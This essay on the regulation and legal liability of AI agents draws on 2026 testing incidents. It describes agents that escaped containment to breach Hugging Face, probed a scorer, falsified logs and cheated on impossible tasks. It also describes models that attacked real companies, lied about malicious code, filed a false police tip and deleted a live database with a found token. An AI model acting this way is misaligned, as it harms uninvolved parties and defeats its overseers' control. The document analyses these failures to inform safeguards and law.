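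METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI had at first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended weakness. They searched Hugging Face for clues to how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

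Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. In a test with impossible tasks and no accepted way to give up, that persistence led to increasingly risky attempts to cheat.

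METR inferred the agents' motives from what they wrote, which may not fully explain why they acted. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents had falsified the records of some commands, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, agreed its seven questions with METR and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR states that it disclosed any important redactions. The participation figures are reasonably reliable because METR could trace messages on the board to particular agents.

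### Warning signs and California's allegations

The attack in July followed weeks of similar activity. OpenAI's own reports describe several occasions on which its staff could have intervened:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were passing messages through the package service. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
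- On 4 July, the agents' activity made the service crash. The next day, staff discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew of, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

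California takes a harsher view of the same events. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed under state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards during experiments, and that it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by promising strict control of such tests. California still has to prove these allegations.

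The two accounts agree on a good deal. OpenAI accepts that it turned off safeguards but argues that it had to in order to measure what the models could do. This explains why filters were missing but not why monitors were, since a monitor that only alerts a person does not prevent the agent from showing its full ability. OpenAI already used such monitors on much of its other work.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's explanation fits the July outage, when people with different pieces of information apparently failed to combine them. It fits the 27 June alert less well, because the staff who responded had found both the message board and its connection to the test, and still let the test continue. Whether that was a reasonable mistake depends on what else they knew, which OpenAI has not published in detail.

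The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give full details. Other alleged targets include informational websites and a foreign government's health databases. OpenAI had said in late July that it knew of no other activity on the scale or severity of the Hugging Face attack. Both statements could be true, since most of the 80 cases may have been minor, but outsiders cannot tell without the details.

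### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the ExploitGym test, locked away the research model and removed the package service from the environment where agents run. It has since added more layers of network isolation, so a flaw in one service should no longer be enough to let an agent out. Software must now monitor the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or evaluation.

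The company also now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this rule had applied on 27 June and OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, the test would probably have stopped eleven days before the July attack began. New training is meant to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. In August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company checked these safeguards.

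### Other failures during testing

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents, and a fourth later. All four happened in the misconfigured tests mentioned in the previous section, where the models' instructions described a simulated exercise with a fictional target.

The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to a public library used by programmers worldwide. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and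 deleted records. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran that episode from various points, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model attacked about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness.

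A different failure became public in October. Anthropic had told a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, the model used the page's form to submit a false tip, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited purchases, new accounts and "anything destructive", but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective acted on it. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, adds that Claude models filed visa forms during tests.

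AISI had a containment failure while testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Semafor reports that a Claude Mythos model wrote malicious code and created fake accounts to persuade a human developer to add the code to a project. It then falsely told people that the code was an innocent mistake. AISI had asked for offensive behaviour, but not against real people.

### Which failures could known measures have prevented?

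These failures could have happened for three reasons. Perhaps no known measure would have worked. Perhaps a suitable measure existed, but the developer did not use it or used it badly. Or perhaps the measure worked, but nobody had a duty to report or repair the problem. The first calls for research, while law can help with the other two.

The Hugging Face break-in was mainly a failure to use known safety measures. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service, but they could do so only because OpenAI had connected the service to their sandboxes, and OpenAI was able to remove it afterwards. OpenAI also already knew how to build a monitor that could have caught the attack. It estimates that the system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate with hindsight, and METR's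 inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, but OpenAI has little to gain from such an admission.

By contrast, the measure worked in the case of the 27 June alert. The tool detected the agents, and staff identified the test responsible. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to such a warning and who can stop a test, which suggests that the old rules were inadequate.

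Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents were also mainly failures to use known measures properly. The company believes they would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. Reliable training would have been a second line of defence, but nobody yet knows how to provide it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30 per cent of the time. Developers also cannot rely on every monitor. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors would have blocked the attack, but one that reads the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed it, because that reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated.

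Anthropic could have prevented the false police tip with a simple technical measure, such as blocking form submissions or using saved copies of web pages instead of live ones. It has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. The logs contained the tip from the day the model sent it, but Anthropic did not find it until 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Logs are of little use to the police unless someone is required to review them promptly.

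The AISI case is harder to classify because the reports describe what the model did but contain little about which safeguards AISI had in place or why they failed.

There is also too little evidence to establish how often a missing legal duty made things worse. In *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, Chan (2026) reports that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed the intrusions and depended on Anthropic to tell them. Anthropic did so once it found the incidents, but the fourth, from January, remained undiscovered until August. To help before then, a duty to report would have had to come with a duty to look for incidents, because a company cannot report what it has not found. Whether existing rules, such as the EU's on incident reporting, already covered any of these cases is a separate question.

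### Harm before release

All of this harm came from testing, not from customers using a product. Some of the models were already on sale, but the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not, and OpenAI had no plans to sell it. OpenAI chose the test, the safeguards and the level of risk, with no deployer to set tighter permissions and no buyer to demand a safer product.

Much of the harm fell on people who had no say in those choices. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target. It had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked their requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff had to switch to a model they could run on their own computers.

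Isolating a test mostly protects other people, as does limiting how often a purchasing agent queries a stranger's website. OpenAI had some reason of its own to be careful, since the agents also broke into its research computers. But stricter isolation slows research, and a developer that weighs only its own losses will accept more risk than the people it puts at risk would. Rules that take effect when a product goes on sale would not have changed that calculation for a model OpenAI never meant to sell.

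## Why can better engineering not close every gap?

Better engineering makes safeguards cheaper and more reliable, but it does not give a company a reason to install ones that mainly protect other people, such as stricter isolation of OpenAI's tests. Lawmakers can give it a reason by making harm expensive for the company or by requiring the safeguards.

Other gaps would remain even if every company wanted to behave well. Engineers can build an agent that obeys a website's owner or one that obeys the visitor, but they cannot find out by experiment whose permission should count. They also cannot determine how much risk strangers should have to bear, or who should compensate a stranger when something goes wrong. Somebody has to decide these matters before engineers can build agents that follow the decisions.

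### When a worthwhile safeguard does not pay

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four factors that favour either liability or advance regulation as a way of controlling accident risks.

Several factors affect whether the law should hold companies liable for harm or regulate their precautions in advance. If a company understands its own risks better than a public authority does, it makes sense to let the company choose its precautions and pay for its mistakes. Liability works less well when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, because it has little reason to worry about losses beyond its means. The same is true when nobody is likely to sue, since a company can ignore harm that nobody traces to it. But liability costs less to administer, because courts deal only with the accidents that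 happen, while inspectors have to check careful companies as well as careless ones.

An invented example illustrates the middle two factors. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million loss to outsiders from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Expected harm falls from $5 million a year to $1 million, so society is better off by $1 million a year after paying for the safeguard. Whether a company will buy it depends on how much of the $4 million in prevented harm the company would otherwise have to pay.

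| Company's position | Expected payout without safeguard | Expected payout with safeguard | Saving | Worth $3m to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays in full | $5.0m | $1.0m | $4.0m | Yes |
| Can pay only $200m | $2.0m | $0.4m | $1.6m | No |
| Can pay in full, but courts hold it liable half the time | $2.5m | $0.5m | $2.0m | No |
| As above, with double damages | $5.0m | $1.0m | $4.0m | Yes |
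| Can pay only $200m, with double damages | $2.0m | $0.4m | $1.6m | No |

Double damages correct the incentive of a rich company that often escapes liability. They don't change the incentive of a company that can pay only $200 million, because it loses $200 million whether the judgment is for $500 million or $1 billion. In this example, liability alone makes the safeguard worth buying only if the company has at least $375 million at stake.

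A legal requirement works differently because a company can be penalized even if no accident happens. The company with $200 million would be $1.4 million a year worse off with the safeguard, so if inspectors caught every violation, a yearly fine slightly above that amount would persuade it to adopt the safeguard. If they caught one in ten, the fine would have to be about $14 million, which the company could still pay.

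The requirement helps only if the regulator is right about how well the safeguard works. If the safeguard reduces the risk only to 0.5 per cent, each year it prevents $2.5 million of harm but costs $3 million, so every company that installs it wastes half a million dollars. Even with an effective safeguard, inspections that cost more than $1 million a year per company would use up the whole benefit.

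The largest AI developers could pay $500 million, so higher damages would affect them, but many deployers could not pay that much. A small firm with $2 million in assets can lose no more than that, so installing the safeguard would save it only $16,000 a year in expected payouts, however high the damages. A rule that makes only deployers pay would therefore put liability on many firms that cannot cover it. A large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay, including the largest developers.

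Agents also make it easier for companies to escape lawsuits, because an injured party has to discover the harm and then trace it through the agent to a company. A supplier that loses business because an agent sent someone else a false accusation may never learn of the message. Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack, but it removed the intruder without knowing whose it was.

Knowledge is harder to assess. Developers know more about their agents than outsiders do, which by Shavell's reasoning favours liability. But this gap exists partly because developers disclose so little. Of the thirty agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 25 had no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by others. Deployers therefore have little evidence for choosing between agents, and courts have little evidence for deciding whether a developer was careful.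 A disclosure requirement could improve both decisions without requiring the regulator to choose any safeguards.

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally an advantage. Regulation can set a minimum for companies that expect to escape liability, while liability gives other companies a reason to deal with dangers the regulator has missed. In an earlier working paper, Shavell (1983) argued for direct constraints especially on activities that present significant hazards to health or the environment. An office vending machine falls well outside that category, but a test in which hundreds of agents try to break into software with the usual filters off is more likely to belong in it.

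### Where a rule should fall in the chain

Lawmakers who decide to require a safeguard must also decide who has to provide it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to study what happens when they choose badly. Their model has a regulator, a "generalist" that creates a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist" that adapts it for a particular market. They act in this order:

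1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the technology to a certain level of safety and performance.
4. The specialist develops it further for its own market.
5. The finished product brings in revenue, which the companies share.

Either company can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing.

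In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters and customers pay more for a safer product. Call the generalist's level of safety b₀ and the final level b₁. If the generalist receives a share δ of the revenue, the profits are:

- generalist: δrb₁ − c₀b₀²
- specialist: (1 − δ)rb₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine the companies' costs. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the one before.

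For example, suppose r is 2, both cost figures are 1, and revenue is always split equally. Without regulation, each company adds 0.5 units of safety, for a total of 1.0, and earns 0.75. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9, which is less than it already reaches. The generalist can then spend nothing on safety, knowing that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.9 by itself. The specialist does so because a profit of 0.09 is better than none. The rule therefore lowers the product's safety from 1.0 to 0.9, and the generalist earns more.

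| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Specialist must reach 2.0 | 0.59 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.66 | 0.00 |
| Generalist must reach 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Generalist must reach 1.0 and specialist 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

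A demanding rule on the specialist alone improves safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. Rules on both companies achieve the same level of safety and leave both better off than they were without regulation. Without rules, each company does too little safety work because it pays the full cost of its own work and receives only half of the resulting revenue. Both would gain if both did more, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so unless rules bind them both.

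My numbers for dividing revenue would be too simple for a real negotiation, where the companies could bargain again once they knew the rules.

Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain and find that the effect persists across a wide range of settings. In a numerical example with three specialists and both performance and safety, a rule on the specialists alone made the product less safe in two of the three markets.

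The effect can occur only if, without regulation, the generalist would spend something on safety and the specialist would make a profit. Developers do spend money on resistance to prompt injection because customers want it, and a weak rule on deployers might lead them to spend less. Customers have much less reason to pay for a measure that protects strangers. If a developer already spends nothing on such a measure, a rule on deployers can't reduce that spending. Even then, a rule on deployers alone may achieve little, because only the developer can retrain the model.

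### What the user wants, and what the agent may do to get it

Requiring a safeguard assumes that someone has already decided what the AI agent should and should not do. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) approaches that decision through two older bodies of thought about delegation. The first is economic research on the problems that arise when you rely on someone who knows more than you do and may want something different. The second is the common law of agency, which sets out the duties of people who act for others.

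Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Kolt groups these problems under information, discretion and loyalty, and all three arise with the purchasing agent.

An AI agent that buys stationery for a company may read forty suppliers' websites and show an employee three offers. Engineers can log everything it read, but somebody must decide which facts it has to tell the employee without being asked. If the employee tells it to cut stationery costs by a tenth, it also has discretion over how. It might choose thinner paper, sign a two-year contract or bluff about a rival supplier's price, and a spending cap permits all three.

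An agent's loyalty is in doubt if, for example, the company that sells it earns a commission from one of the suppliers. The agent can then recommend that supplier without exceeding its permissions, and the purchasing company may not notice. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that computer science currently has no equivalent of the legal duties to be loyal and to avoid conflicts of interest. They propose adding these duties to value alignment, the training that steers a model towards acceptable behaviour.

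A perfectly loyal agent would help the purchasing company, but a supplier might be worse off because the agent could be an excellent liar. Engineers can train an agent to favour either honesty to the supplier or loyalty to the user, but somebody has to decide when honesty takes priority.

Kolt also doubts that employers' usual ways of controlling human agents, which are to reward good work, watch staff and punish disloyalty, will work on software. An AI agent does not fear dismissal, its decisions may be impossible to interpret, and it can act too fast and too often for a person to follow. The legal duties therefore have to fall on the people and companies around it, though which ones is an open question.

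### Many hands and an injured stranger

Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. AI products are prone to this problem because, as Laufer and colleagues note, several companies work on them before they reach a customer.

Suppose the purchasing agent wrongly tells a supplier's customers that the supplier is a fraud, and the supplier loses $100,000 in orders. The developer trained a model that sometimes states guesses as facts. The company that built the agent product left out an approval step for accusations. The deployer told the agent to be tough on late deliveries, and an employee ignored a warning. With good logs, an investigator might establish that the message would not have gone out if any one of the four had acted differently, but that would not show how they should divide the $100,000 loss.

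Lawmakers could make the deployer pay because it chose to use the agent, or the developer because it can improve the model for everyone. They could also let the supplier recover its full loss from one company and leave that company to pursue the others for their shares. The choice among these rules affects who takes precautions, but it is also a judgment about who ought to bear a loss.

If the company can pay in full and victims always sue, the $500 million example isolates that second issue. Under strict liability, the company expects to pay $5 million a year in damages without the safeguard, or $4 million with it ($3 million for the safeguard and $1 million in damages), so it installs the safeguard. Under negligence, if the safeguard is the legal standard of care, the company also installs it, because it then owes no damages. Safety is the same under both rules, but the remaining $1 million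 a year in expected harm falls on the company under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

An engineer also cannot say whether that remaining risk is acceptable. A yearly chance of 0.2 per cent adds up to about 2 per cent over ten years. Whether people who gain nothing from the agent should have to live with that is a political and moral choice. A good estimate of the risk can improve that choice.

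### Amazon v. Perplexity

The question of whose permission counts has already reached an American appeals court. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. The user agrees to this, but Amazon objects. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

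Amazon and Perplexity had tried engineering first. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes Amazon's allegations that Perplexity's Comet identified itself to Amazon's servers as ordinary Chrome, and that Perplexity got around a technical barrier within 24 hours of Amazon introducing it in August 2025. If that is right, better blocking or better evasion would have given either company only a temporary advantage.

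On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop accessing Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge found the access probably unlawful because Amazon had not authorised it, whether or not the users had. On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order, holding that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. It did not rule that a user's permission outweighs an owner's refusal.

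Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's computer carries out the instructions, so on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges therefore considered the user to be the one who entered Amazon's system. They described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

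The result could be different for an agent that runs on its developer's servers, even if it bought the same toaster for the same person with the same permission. Cooley warns developers that agents carry more legal risk when their communications bypass the user's computer. Developers now have a legal reason to route communications through that computer, much as Wu predicted that programmers would write code around the edges of a law. It is hard to see why Amazon's right to refuse an agent should depend on the route the data takes.

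The judges expressly limited their decision to the two hacking statutes. They left open claims for breach of contract or other wrongs, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says that if every website can set legally binding conditions on access, people may accidentally incur serious liability through ordinary browsing. But he also says that Amazon had made its wishes clear, and that website owners need some power to exclude visitors to fend off attacks.

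On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint that Amazon filed on 21 September, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The August decision rested on what those servers did, so the accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon can prove it.

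Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the details are in secure storage where Muse can use them without seeing them. Engineers could settle that part of the dispute by examining the software. Even flawless storage would not settle Amazon's other argument, that a business should be free to refuse outside shopping services. Amazon also has a commercial interest in refusing agents, because they bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages.

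### The case for relying on existing tools

None of this shows that lawmakers need to write new rules for AI agents. Desai and Riedl argue that software interfaces, value alignment and existing law already restrain agents considerably. They use agency law to list the harms to prevent, then look for ways to prevent them in software. Many supposedly new problems, such as mistaken purchases and doubts about whether a contract is binding, also arose in earlier forms of remote commerce. Where alignment falls short, as with loyalty, they want engineers to improve it. The explanations they want from agents could also come before an action, in time to prevent a mistake.

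Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly for restraint. New technologies, from the printing press to the elevator and the chatbot, have inspired wonder, then fear, then legislation. Dickinson believes that the general law of contracts, injuries and crime can usually handle them, because fraud committed with a new machine is still fraud. Legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, so a rule written too early may lock in an early design or discourage experiments, and agencies find it slow and difficult to update. Large companies may also influence new rules in their favour. Dickinson accepts that the law should sometimes change, but wants changes to be "rare, modest, and general".

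The Amazon case supports this argument. A statute against hacking proved poorly suited to deciding who may send a shopping assistant to a website, while ordinary contract law remained available. If Congress had rushed in 2025 to require every agent to get the site owner's consent, large shops could have used that rule to keep out price-comparison services. The appeals judges decided only what they had to, which left room for a better answer.

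Opponents of new legislation have a good case on questions of permission and compensation. These questions need a legal answer, but courts can often work one out from existing principles. The disadvantage is that this takes time. Nine months after Amazon sued, it had only a preliminary answer to a narrow question about two statutes. Courts also can't rule on a dispute until somebody brings it to them.

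The argument for relying on engineering is weaker where a company has no reason to be careful. Desai and Riedl show that interfaces can restrain an agent, but they don't show that a company will pay for restraints that protect strangers. Some agents also don't use the interfaces that websites provide for software. Perplexity's assistant, for example, looks at screenshots and clicks through pages meant for people. Value alignment has a similar limit, since developers decide how much of it to pay for and whose interests it serves.

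Dickinson's knowledge problem is a serious objection to detailed safety requirements, and it matches the first of Shavell's factors. But the general law of injuries works mainly through liability, which has the weaknesses in the $500 million example. It gives little incentive to be careful to the company that can pay only $200 million, and none to the company whose victims never find out who harmed them.

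Even so, a remedy need not be specific to AI. Many countries require drivers to carry insurance because they can easily cause more harm than they could pay for. A similar rule could apply to any business that might cause more harm than it could pay for, and it would be as general as Dickinson wants. It would help only victims who know whom to sue, so lawmakers would still need a way to make companies look for and report the harm their agents have done.

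## Who is liable when an agent causes harm?

A victim who knows whose agent caused the harm still needs a legal claim that fits what happened. A contract claim requires a broken promise, and a negligence claim requires a failure to take reasonable care. Product liability requires a defect, and most serious crimes require intent. Agency law depends on how much authority someone gave the agent. Judges developed these tests for people and physical goods.

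The purchasing agent could sign a bad contract, leak a supplier's data or break into a stranger's computers. American law, which varies from state to state, gives the victim of the bad contract a good claim and the victim of the break-in a doubtful one.

### A contract nobody wanted

A company's AI agent replies "we accept" to a supplier's offer of $50,000 worth of chairs for an office with twelve employees. The company refuses to pay, and the supplier sues.

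The company cannot escape the deal just because no person saw it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract without human review. A private instruction to spend no more than $5,000 does not help the company much either. Under agency law, a business that makes someone appear to have authority must usually honour that person's agreements with outsiders who reasonably believed in that authority. An AI agent may not legally be an agent, but a supplier that receives an acceptance from the company's purchasing mailbox can make a similar argument. The Canadian tribunal in the Air Canada case rejected the suggestion that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own words.

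The company has a better defence if the supplier knew, or should have known, that the order was a mistake. Courts are reluctant to let a seller take advantage of an obvious error, and an order of 400 chairs for twelve people may be one. If the supplier hid instructions in its quote to make the agent accept, the company can refuse to pay, and the supplier may have committed fraud.

Otherwise the company pays and tries to recover the money from the firm that sold it the agent. How much it recovers depends mostly on their contract, and software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability. If the cap is a year's fees of $3,000, the company recovers at most that much of its $50,000. Negligence and product liability law rarely help it recover the rest, because they mainly compensate people for injuries and damaged property. Under the economic loss rule, a buyer who has only lost money because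 of a product usually has to rely on the contract. This seems fair, since the company decided how much authority to give the agent and could have required approval for large orders.

### A leaked quote

In the second case, the agent tells one supplier that a rival has offered $41 a chair. If the purchasing company had promised to keep quotes confidential, the rival has a strong claim, because a party that breaks a contract is usually liable even if it was careful. Proving the loss is harder, since the rival must show that it would have won the order if its price had stayed secret.

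Without such a promise, the rival could try trade secret law, but it would have to show that the price was valuable and secret and that the company had reason to know it should stay secret. It could also claim negligence. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", according to the state's Senate Judiciary Committee. A company that lets one agent negotiate with both suppliers, without checking what it passes between them, has arguably not used ordinary care. However, the rival has lost only money, and the economic loss rule often defeats claims by strangers too.

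The rival might sue the developer as well. The developer would answer that the purchasing company had chosen to give one agent both quotes. Such arguments can become complicated when more parties are involved. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had trouble with a login. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. Somebody had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, Cursor had built the agent, and Anthropic had trained the model. Courts can divide a loss by each party's share of the fault, but experts will disagree about the shares.

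Product liability can reduce the need to argue about whether someone was careless. A product may be defective because its design is unsafe or its warnings are inadequate, and in most states a victim can sue without having bought it. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, so plaintiffs tend to plead several theories at once. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines strict product liability and negligence claims over both design and warnings. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a state lawsuit that adds a public nuisance claim to these theories. A leaked price would be a poor test case because it injures no one and damages no property.

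Criminal law barely applies. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime, but an accidental leak does not qualify, because prosecutors must prove that a person acted knowingly and intended to benefit someone other than the owner.

### A break-in nobody intended

In the third case, an employee asks the agent to find the lowest price for printer toner. Without being told to, the agent finds a leaked password online, logs into a wholesaler's private database and reads what other customers pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a similar incident in Australia, where a user asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

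The wholesaler has no contract with the purchasing company. Under agency law, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, sometimes including acts it has forbidden. If an employee had used the stolen password to find cheap toner, the company might well have had to pay. But a court would have to extend that rule from people to software. The wholesaler could possibly claim negligence if the company or the developer ignored a known danger, or it could bring a product liability claim, for which it would have to show that a safer design was feasible. The economic loss rule may again block either claim.

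The obvious claim is hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute in Amazon's case against Perplexity. The Act punishes anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Victims can also sue under it, but they have to prove a violation, so they too must show intent.

It is hard to find anyone with the necessary intent. The employee wanted cheap toner, and the developer wanted a useful model and had never heard of the wholesaler. The agent entered the database, and its written reasoning may even contain a plan to do so, but it is not a person whom a court can convict. A company's intentions are normally those of the people who work for it, and none of them intended the agent to enter the database.

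Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that an agent may do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet nobody would be liable under current law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, relays the warning from a Bloomberg report. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, draws the same contrast between a human intruder, for whom the law is clear, and an autonomous agent. Weil's warning is too strong as a general statement, because a careless company can still be liable for negligence. It is more convincing when the developer and the deployer took every reasonable precaution and the agent broke in anyway. The wholesaler then bears the loss, because nobody had a guilty mind or failed to take care.

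Plaintiffs and prosecutors can partly close this gap. A person who deliberately uses software to break into a computer is as guilty as one who types the commands by hand. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts may also treat people as knowing something if they thought it highly likely and deliberately avoided finding out. A manager who has twice seen the agent use stolen passwords, and then asks staff to stop sending the reports, is in a weak position. Even so, wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, and the federal statute requires intent. California's own hacking law may be easier to use, because it covers anyone who "knowingly" causes a computer to be accessed without permission.

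Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, also prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Defendants may still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable, and may present evidence about other parties' share of the fault. The section does not create a claim, so if the wholesaler's case depends on somebody having acted knowingly, the wholesaler still has to prove that.

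### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

The main private suit over OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face tests these ideas. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, filed it in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI's staff caused the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". As evidence, LASST points to the company's decisions to switch off safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended. The alert of 27 June may help LASST's case, because the staff who investigated it learned that agents in the test were passing messages, but that does not show they knew the agents would attack another company.

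LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires private plaintiffs to have suffered their own loss. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST argues that it meets this requirement because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a comparable argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which gives LASST's argument some support. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

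LASST is asking for a court order that would forbid OpenAI to knowingly access computers without authorisation, either itself or through its agents. It is not seeking damages. A court could punish a breach of the order as contempt, which would make a second attack more expensive for OpenAI. But the order would cover only knowing access, so the difficulty of showing what OpenAI knew would remain.

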